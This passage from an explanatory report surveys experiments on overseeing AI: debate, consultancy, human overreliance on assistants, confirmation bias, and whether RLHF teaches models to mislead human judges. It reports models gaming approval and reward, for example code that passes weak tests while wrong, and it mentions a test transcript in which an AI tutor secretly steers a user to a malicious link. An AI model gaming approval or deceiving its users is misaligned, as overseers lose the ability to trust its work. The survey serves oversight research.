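All of these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and later systems can do much of the work that ChatGPT failed at. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes code, runs it, and returns any errors or mismatched results to the model for another attempt. It presents this as a remedy for the AI-led teams' poor performance. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* appeared by June 2026. *Reproduction, Not Generation*, a blog post by the AI vendor K-Dense, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code scored 78% on a reproduction benchmark released that month, with 221 tasks from 54 papers.

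The 37% and 78% figures are not comparable as measures of AI working alone, because the papers, the tasks and the role of people all differed. The newer figure also concerns the part of the work that people found easy in 2024. An agent reproducing a result can compare its number with the published one and try again if they differ. An agent looking for errors in the original code has no such check, because code with an error can still reproduce the published number. The assisted teams fell behind in finding these errors, and a high reproduction score does not show how many an agent would find.

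In the newer study of default judgments described earlier, reviewers with an assistant were faster and more accurate than reviewers alone.

Outside experiments, it can be hard to tell which of the three kinds of review has taken place. K-Dense reports that Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the 76,139 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Such detectors make mistakes, but if the estimate is close, AI alone wrote about 16,000 reviews that were submitted under a person's name, and the conference counted them all as completed reviews.

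## Whether judges decide better when AI systems argue before them

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge hears a case for each answer, whereas a reviewer who reads a critique learns only what is wrong with an output. Irving and colleagues hypothesised in 2018 that debate would favour the truth. Researchers have since tested this on questions whose answers they already knew, by comparing how often judges pick the right answer after a debate and after some other kind of help. Some found no benefit, while others found gains of ten or even twenty percentage points.

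### Stories the judge could skim

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 judges answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. They had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. Fourteen hired writers, who had read the stories, argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations from the text. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

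On the roughly half of questions with the most clearly tempting wrong answers, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

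The two writers never replied to each other, so this was hardly a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), largely the same team hired writers to rebut the original arguments and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges given the story and quotations picked the right answer 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, so that judges would abstain unless they were fairly sure, the arguments still made no difference.

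In both experiments the judge had the story open. A quotation that led to the right page may have been enough, and reading an argument by someone paid to mislead the judge took time.

### Stories the judge never saw

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the stories from the judges. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. One round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round.

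The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assigned the expert a side at random, so the expert defended a wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled experts would widen debate's lead over consultancy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled one might have found. In consultancy, 52% of the errors occurred because the expert obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled expert would presumably do better. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the researchers only introduced consultancy in June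 2023, four months after the debates began.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear gain from debate, using a newer model and more careful prompting. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the study used the one that a model rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only the ones it verified. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Language-model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

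Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. These results are the strongest experimental support for the idea that debate favours the truth, though they come from a task in which an honest debater can usually find a sentence that settles the question.

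### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right only half the time, and a judge who doesn't believe it hears only one side of the case. Michael and colleagues chose this setup deliberately, as a worst case of what can happen when a model trained on human approval learns to sound right. It is a reasonable stand-in for a model that may be deceiving its overseers, but a poor one for a model that tries to answer correctly and usually succeeds.

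Most of debate's advantage over a single AI consultant came from letting the judge read both sides, even without rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. On the questions they classed as hard, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after reading one consultant, 62.0% after reading two consultants, one for each answer, and 65.7% after a debate. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.2% of the time with two consultants and 82.5% with a debate.

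The judge could also just ask the model and believe the answer. Khan and colleagues report that a model judge able to read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so someone who accepted its answers would have done slightly better than the people who judged the debates. But this works only if the model is trying to be right, and overseers want debate for cases where they can't assume that.

Researchers can approximate this comparison with open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic, and problems that combine text with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers picked the consultant's side at random. It had no consistent lead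 over open consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Judges did better with debate than with open consultancy when the stronger model was wrong, and worse when it was right.

A debate can help a judge catch errors without improving the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong. If a debate leads the judge to reject 8 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, accuracy stays at 75%, the same as accepting everything, but the judge has caught about a third of the errors. Catching them may be worth eight false alarms when a code change could take down a hospital's records, but it would be a waste of time for a choice of button colour.

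### Missing facts and missing skill

In the hidden-story experiments, the judge lacks a fact that the honest debater can supply. For example, a judge who reads a verified quotation saying that the captain died in the second chapter needs no special ability to see which answer is right. But someone reviewing a difficult proof may read every line and still be unable to tell whether it works, and quoting a line won't help much.

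An engineer with 400 code changes and no time to open them lacks information, much like a judge who has not read the story. A critic can quote the three lines that matter, and a program can confirm that those lines are in the change. The hidden-story results therefore offer more hope when there is too much to review than when the material is too difficult. Most of the benefit may come from the quotations, though, as it did for Parrish and colleagues.

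*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case with more recent models and nothing hidden from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model wrote a solution and defended it, a critic then agreed or disagreed with reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. This was compared with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it thought was false.

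Debate improved judges' decisions in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains were 14 to 16 percentage points on a scale that averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The main improvement was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains shrank to about 7 points.

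Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that debate works only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges stopped checking. Without a critic, one of these judges, a small OpenAI model, did its own verification in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge began to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

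With five pairings, this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. The three successes also involved the most capable pairs of models, which might explain them instead.

Where debate worked, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. Similarly, with CriticGPT, a person's help did not lead to more bugs being found. A firm might reasonably ask why it should not use the critic's verdict directly. One answer is that checking the critic's claims would matter much more if somebody were trying to deceive the judge, which nobody was in this experiment.

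The rebuttals were also unnecessary. A judge who saw only the solution and the critic's first response did as well as one who read the full exchange, and the two verdicts agreed at least 94% of the time in the successful pairings. Arnesen and colleagues had likewise found judges equally accurate after one turn and two. One good critique may therefore be enough for a reviewer who wants help with a single decision, but these results are little evidence about the value of rebuttals in training, where the threat of a reply is supposed to discourage debaters from lying.

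### A judge who already knows the model's answer

The experiments with hidden stories keep the judge neutral, because the judge does not know which answer the model would give if asked. Reviewers at work usually know the model's answer, because they are reviewing it, and they also know that the model is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia et al., AAAI 2026) studies this situation. It reanalyses the 2022 experiment in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant and better than they did alone, and then reports two new experiments.

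In the reanalysis, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Talking to the model may not have done harm, because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. That strategy can do better than the person or the model alone even if the person never catches the model in a mistake, and its advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern did not appear on the questions about stories, so the gain on those still needs another explanation.

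The first new experiment used two-option questions on subjects the participants knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Each of 192 people answered four questions, which the researchers picked so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants guessed alone, then chatted with the model before giving a final answer. Half of them also read an argument for each option before the chat, which amounts to a one-round debate.

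Participants were right 55% of the time on their first guesses. After the chat, those without the arguments reached 69% and those with them reached 73%. Anyone who always accepted the model's direct answer would have scored 75%. Only the group without the arguments fell short of that by a statistically significant margin.

The arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, and unlike Kenton and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss on the ones it got right. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. In the extended version of the paper, they also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several questions. In 20 others, the model had switched to arguing for the right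 answer.

The main experiment gave people more time and better pay, and let them search the web. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks and saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each one. They knew GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; its actual accuracy was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question without using AI. Half of them also had a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

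The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. The first wave of participants did slightly worse with the list than without it. The second wave, who were paid $15 for each correct answer, showed no significant difference. Another ten people used only web searches and also averaged 73%. The best two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answer.

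The title refers to how people's confidence changed. Reading GPT-4's answer made them more confident in it, and doing the research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong, though they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". People seem to have treated every confirmed detail as support for the conclusion, although a wrong answer can contain many correct details.

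Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help on two-option questions, and neither was a debate with several rounds. They note that the lists were mediocre, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Expert judges, stronger protocols or easier questions might produce less confirmation bias, and the researchers write that their null results "say little" about scalable oversight more broadly. Companies should still worry about the narrower finding that people who know a system is usually right can work hard at checking it and finish no more accurate than if they had not checked at all.

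### Human judges and current models

The table gives the judges' accuracy in each experiment that reports it, next to the best comparison that experiment offers. It leaves out the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, in which all the judges were models.

| Study | Judges | What judges lacked | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round (about half the questions) | People | Time to read | 73% (quotations only) | 72% |
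| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Time to read | 75% (quotations only) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 74% (random-side consultant) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 78% (random-side consultant) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | The story | 54% (random-side consultant) | 76% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | People | Expertise | 75% (accepting the model's answer) | 73% |

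Debate has a good record with human judges when they lack the text, can trust the quotations and would otherwise hear from an adviser who is wrong half the time. Its benefit is unproven when judges lack expertise and could accept the answer of a model that is usually right. In their AAAI paper, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model did better with any oversight protocol than with open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues report encouraging results on this point, but only for model judges on tasks where a program can check the answer.

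The most informative experiment for optimists would show people a current model's answers to questions in their own profession, using a model that is right perhaps 90% of the time. One group would also see a trained opponent's objections, and the other would see only the model's own reasoning. Researchers would count how many wrong answers and how many right answers each group rejected. To make the test fair, some of the opponents should be trying to mislead.

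Even if judges reached more correct verdicts, that would not show why they rejected the wrong answers. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that oversight experiments mostly score whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and seldom whether the judge has found the real error. A debater might win by raising a false objection to an answer that is wrong for another reason. To measure this, the researchers assembled worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts had marked or described the errors. One of their tests contains only arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misdescribe its errors. In code review, a developer whose change is rejected for the wrong reason may fix something that was not broken and resubmit the bug.

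## Whether reviewers notice when the AI assistant is wrong

If an AI checker judges 90 of 100 code changes correctly and an engineer accepts all its verdicts, 10 verdicts are still wrong, but now a person has approved them. If the engineer overturns verdicts at random, the results get worse, because most of the verdicts were right. The engineer adds an independent check only if they are more likely to overturn a wrong verdict than a correct one.

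Overreliance means accepting the assistant's view when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring its view when it is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the older term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The same person can overrely on some items and underrely on others, so an average score is a poor measure of either. Researchers have to measure people's accuracy separately on the items where the assistant was right and those where it was wrong.

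They also ask whether the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which is called complementarity. The contractors who filtered out CriticGPT's invented bugs did not clearly achieve this.

### Giving people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues looked for complementarity in fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot and had trained raters label each one accurate or inaccurate. They then trained a Gemini model to check such sentences. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

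The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without help were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several workers was right on 80.6%, so replacing the AI entirely with people would have made the results worse. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

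This handover works only if low confidence marks the sentences the AI gets wrong. The researchers also chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate set to choose it on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### What raters did with each kind of help

The next experiments tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. Nine groups of roughly 70 workers each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and a tenth group worked without help. The selection least likely to steer workers contained only the search results. Others added the quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence score in various combinations. One group saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was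 not, which resembles a one-round debate. Workers with help read several warnings that it could mislead them.

Individual workers were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations, the only form of help that improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin. They were right 68.7% of the time with search results alone, 64.9% with the debate, and 69.8% with everything except the confidence score.

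That last group appears slightly more accurate than the unaided one, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether the AI was right. When the AI was right, 86% of the group's verdicts were correct, against 71.3% for unaided workers. When the AI was wrong, the reported averages imply that about 45% were correct, against 61.5% for unaided workers. The table converts these rates into correct verdicts per 1,000 uncertain sentences.

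| | No help | Search results and quotations | Everything except confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (605 sentences) | 431 | 480 | 520 |
| AI wrong (395 sentences) | 243 | 253 | 178 |
| All 1,000 | 674 | 733 | 698 |

With the fuller report, workers gained 89 correct verdicts by deferring to the AI when it was right, but lost 65 that they would have reached on their own when it was wrong. An average shows only the net gain of 24. With the quotations, workers gained less where the AI was right but did no worse where it was wrong.

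When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence score did significantly worse than unaided workers. Those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. The debate and the search results alone made no measurable difference, whether the AI was right or wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that workers ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as any other version, and the team had not trained the model to argue both sides.

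### Why a better assistant can hide the problem

The same split works for any assistant. Let *p* be the share of items on which it is right. Suppose that its help raises reviewers' accuracy by *a* points on those items and lowers it by *b* points on the others. The change in average accuracy is

p × a − (1 − p) × b,

which is positive whenever *p* is greater than b / (a + b). For the fuller report, *a* is 14.7 and *b* is about 16.5, so it raises the average once the AI is right on more than about 53% of items.

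Now suppose the AI improves until it is right on 900 of 1,000 sentences, and people respond to each kind of help as before. Workers with the fuller report would give 819 correct verdicts, and workers with quotations 778. A company that chose its review tool by average accuracy would pick the fuller report, but its reviewers would catch only 45 of the AI's 100 errors, against 64 with the quotations. Reviewers who accepted every AI verdict unread would give 900 correct verdicts and catch no errors. People may respond differently to a more accurate assistant, but the more often it is right, the less its errors affect average accuracy.

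### Money, time and practice

Jain and colleagues offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided workers correctly rated 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4%. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided workers, so overreliance in this experiment was probably not just due to laziness.

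Every kind of help also slowed workers down. They were most accurate when shown the quotations, but that was among the slowest kinds of help, so it did not clearly increase oversight capacity.

When the team combined the AI's verdicts on confident cases with a majority vote of workers who saw quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than the AI alone, people alone, or the earlier handover without assistance. However, some of these workers had taken part in previous rounds, and practice mattered. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, slightly more than the first group with quotations. The quotations no longer helped, and the complete report, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

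The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the exact percentages are out of date. The experiment is still unusually informative because it varied one part of the assistance at a time and scored the results separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

### Harder and more varied questions

Rishub Jain was also the lead author of a broader test, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 420 crowd workers on questions from nine collections, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. After the researchers dropped one collection that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of questions, and the workers' majority vote was right on 49.9%.

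People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so handing over exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The team's best handover rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. Model confidence was mostly a poor guide to which questions to hand over. People were relatively strong on some of the deception transcripts, but on those transcripts as a whole, confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than random guessing, so a rule like the 0.62 cutoff would fail there.

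The researchers then gave people the questions the model was least sure about, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. On 122 of these questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model's accuracy was 37.7%, so the result meets the definition of complementarity by less than one question.

Most of the gain came on the questions the model got right. On those 46 questions, people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%, or 17.4 points. On the 76 questions it got wrong, they improved from 19.3% to 24.6%, or 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Weighted by the number of questions, the first group contributed 6.6 points of the 9.9-point gain and the second 3.3.

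When the model's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time, and those who did were right less often than those who rejected both (22.0% against 28.9%). Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. By the stricter test that Jain's earlier team used, it was not, because on average people did no worse on these questions with the model's help than without it.

But that average includes losses too. On 15 of the low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and the assisted majority chose a wrong answer, while the unaided majority had been right. Some of these questions asked people to judge humour, as in cartoon captions, and others were long, tedious logical expressions. Xu and colleagues think the effort of checking explains the pattern. With a suggested answer to a question about a long story, readers know what to look for and can find the passage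 quickly. Checking a suggested answer to a nested logical expression means solving it, so tired people take the suggestion.

They also tried breaking each question into parts, much as iterated amplification does, and asking people only about the parts the model was unsure of. This helped with questions that needed several separate facts but failed on every deception transcript in the test. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

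All the workers in the study were laypeople, and GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models. Experts might catch more of its mistakes, particularly in science, where crowd workers had little chance of judging the answer.

### People following a chatbot that is wrong by design

Experimenters can measure overreliance more directly by controlling when the AI errs. Shaw and Nave used this method in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an appealing wrong answer. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

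Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no assistant, and an incorrect one lowered it by 15 points. By the formula above, such an assistant would raise average accuracy even if it were right only 38% of the time. Using it also made people more confident, including after errors, much as people in the confirmation-bias study became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

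Time pressure and payment for correct answers changed how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant lowered accuracy in every condition. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". People accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica report by Kyle Orland, excerpted on the blog werd.io in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

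These figures probably overstate the problem for professional review, because the puzzles are designed to mislead and the participants weren't hired to find the assistant's mistakes. But the puzzles are also short and need no special knowledge, so participants could check the answers much more easily than a reviewer can check an unfamiliar program.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the assistant's. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews the evidence and concludes that these designs reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants in which three forcing designs all failed.

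Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's advice does not stop people from changing a correct one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw advice from an AI that was not a language model. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting an error in 29 and abandoning a correct judgment in 38 (only about 7% of all assessments). Because there were so few switches, the researchers reported only descriptive figures.

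*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 medical trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Having reviewers decide before they see the assistant's report removes most of the time saving, even where it works. An engineer who has to judge each of 400 code changes this way goes back to reviewing 40 a week. A team could require it only for the riskiest changes.

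### Contrasting answers and cheaper checks

Another remedy is to show reviewers the case for more than one answer. In the factuality study, workers who saw two opposing reports did not overrely on the AI, but they also did not benefit from it when it was right. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which contrasting explanations likewise reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people tended to anchor on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

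Helping people check the answer has worked better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This agrees with the factuality study, where quotations helped people but showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts together misled them.

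An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, seems to contradict this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With a model-written explanation, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, so the explanation reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The percentages imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with explanations scored about 12 points higher than the AI alone.

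The difference may lie in how hard the explanation is to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. A reader given a confident explanation of a historical fact has nothing to check it against. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem oneself. The effort of correcting an answer matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people correcting AI-suggested annotations were less likely to fix a mistake if fixing it took extra work or if they thought well of AI.

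For code review, this favours an assistant that gives the engineer a test to run or quotes the relevant lines over one that gives a verdict and a confidence score.

### How much expertise protects reviewers

Specialists resist wrong advice only somewhat better than laypeople. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on judgments about tutoring. When both groups saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. Both groups did better on questions the AI got wrong when they saw no AI suggestion.

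A starker example comes from medicine, although it does not involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

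Users would soon stop trusting a real product that made so many errors, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger in hospitals. Still, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If reviewers' skills fade as Bainbridge expected, companies will have fewer people with that advantage.

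## How human understanding is told apart from approval

People approve what looks right to them, so an approval rate can rise while the work gets no better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback can cause this. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, and asked people to judge each model's work from before and after the training. The judges did not know which version they were seeing.

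Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a story was right, and could consult the story. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers in advance.

After training, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often and the stories 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the reward model. Correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people approved wrong work, counting only the items that both versions got wrong.

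| Task and reward in training | Wrong work approved before RLHF | Wrong work approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgments of story answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges were at least as careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the judges stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests, which the model's incorrect programs often passed.

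### What later work found wrong with the experiment

These results are dated, partly because the models were tiny by today's standards and partly because other researchers found faults in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the code cut each story to its first few hundred words. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that too little remained to answer the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story. Since the model being trained usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, training could reward little besides answers that sounded right.

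Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

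In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen's team defends the setup as realistic, arguing that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that people short of time don't check long documents either. The critics did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

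The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It better supports the narrower claim that approval can diverge from correctness when the training signal cannot distinguish right work from wrong. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, and it misled people much less often. The researchers could detect these effects only because they had an answer key, which an engineer reviewing a new code change does not have.

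### Four things an approval doesn't show

A company can test whether a reviewer understands the work even without an answer key. Suppose a coding agent changes a file-sharing service so that it stores the result of each permission check for ten minutes, instead of querying the database every time a user opens a file. The assistant's summary says that pages load faster and all tests pass, and an engineer approves the change. An examiner could then ask the engineer to do four things without AI help.

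1. Explain the design. Why ten minutes and not an hour, and why not make the database faster?
2. Predict a new case. If the service stores a "yes" at 2:00 and an administrator removes the user's access at 2:03, what happens at 2:05? (The user can still open the file.)
3. Find a seeded error. The examiner alters the code so that it stores each answer under the user's name alone, not the user and the file. Permission for one file now opens every file.
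4. Say how it fails. If the stored answers become unavailable, does the service ask the database, lock everyone out, or let everyone in?

An engineer who has read only the summary might pass the first test, since an assistant's summary often includes the reasons for a design. The second is harder to fake because the case is new. A yes-or-no prediction will be right half the time by luck, but someone guessing on five such questions has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. The third is closest to the reviewer's real job, but easier, because the engineer knows there is something to find.

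Engineers take the check without AI, even though they have it at work, because an assistant could answer all four questions and the examiner would then learn about the assistant instead of the engineer. The check measures whether the engineer could tell if the assistant's answer were wrong, not how well the two perform together.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a lighter everyday measure, a text box where reviewers justify each important decision in their own words. This would take a minute or two per item, but a busy reviewer could paste in the assistant's words.

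### Developers who finished the task and failed the quiz

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who had at least a year's experience with Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. To check their understanding, all of them then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what code did, and explain the library's main ideas.

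All 26 developers with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%). A manager counting finished work would therefore have preferred the group that did worse on the quiz. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time on average.

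Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with the assistant into six patterns of use.

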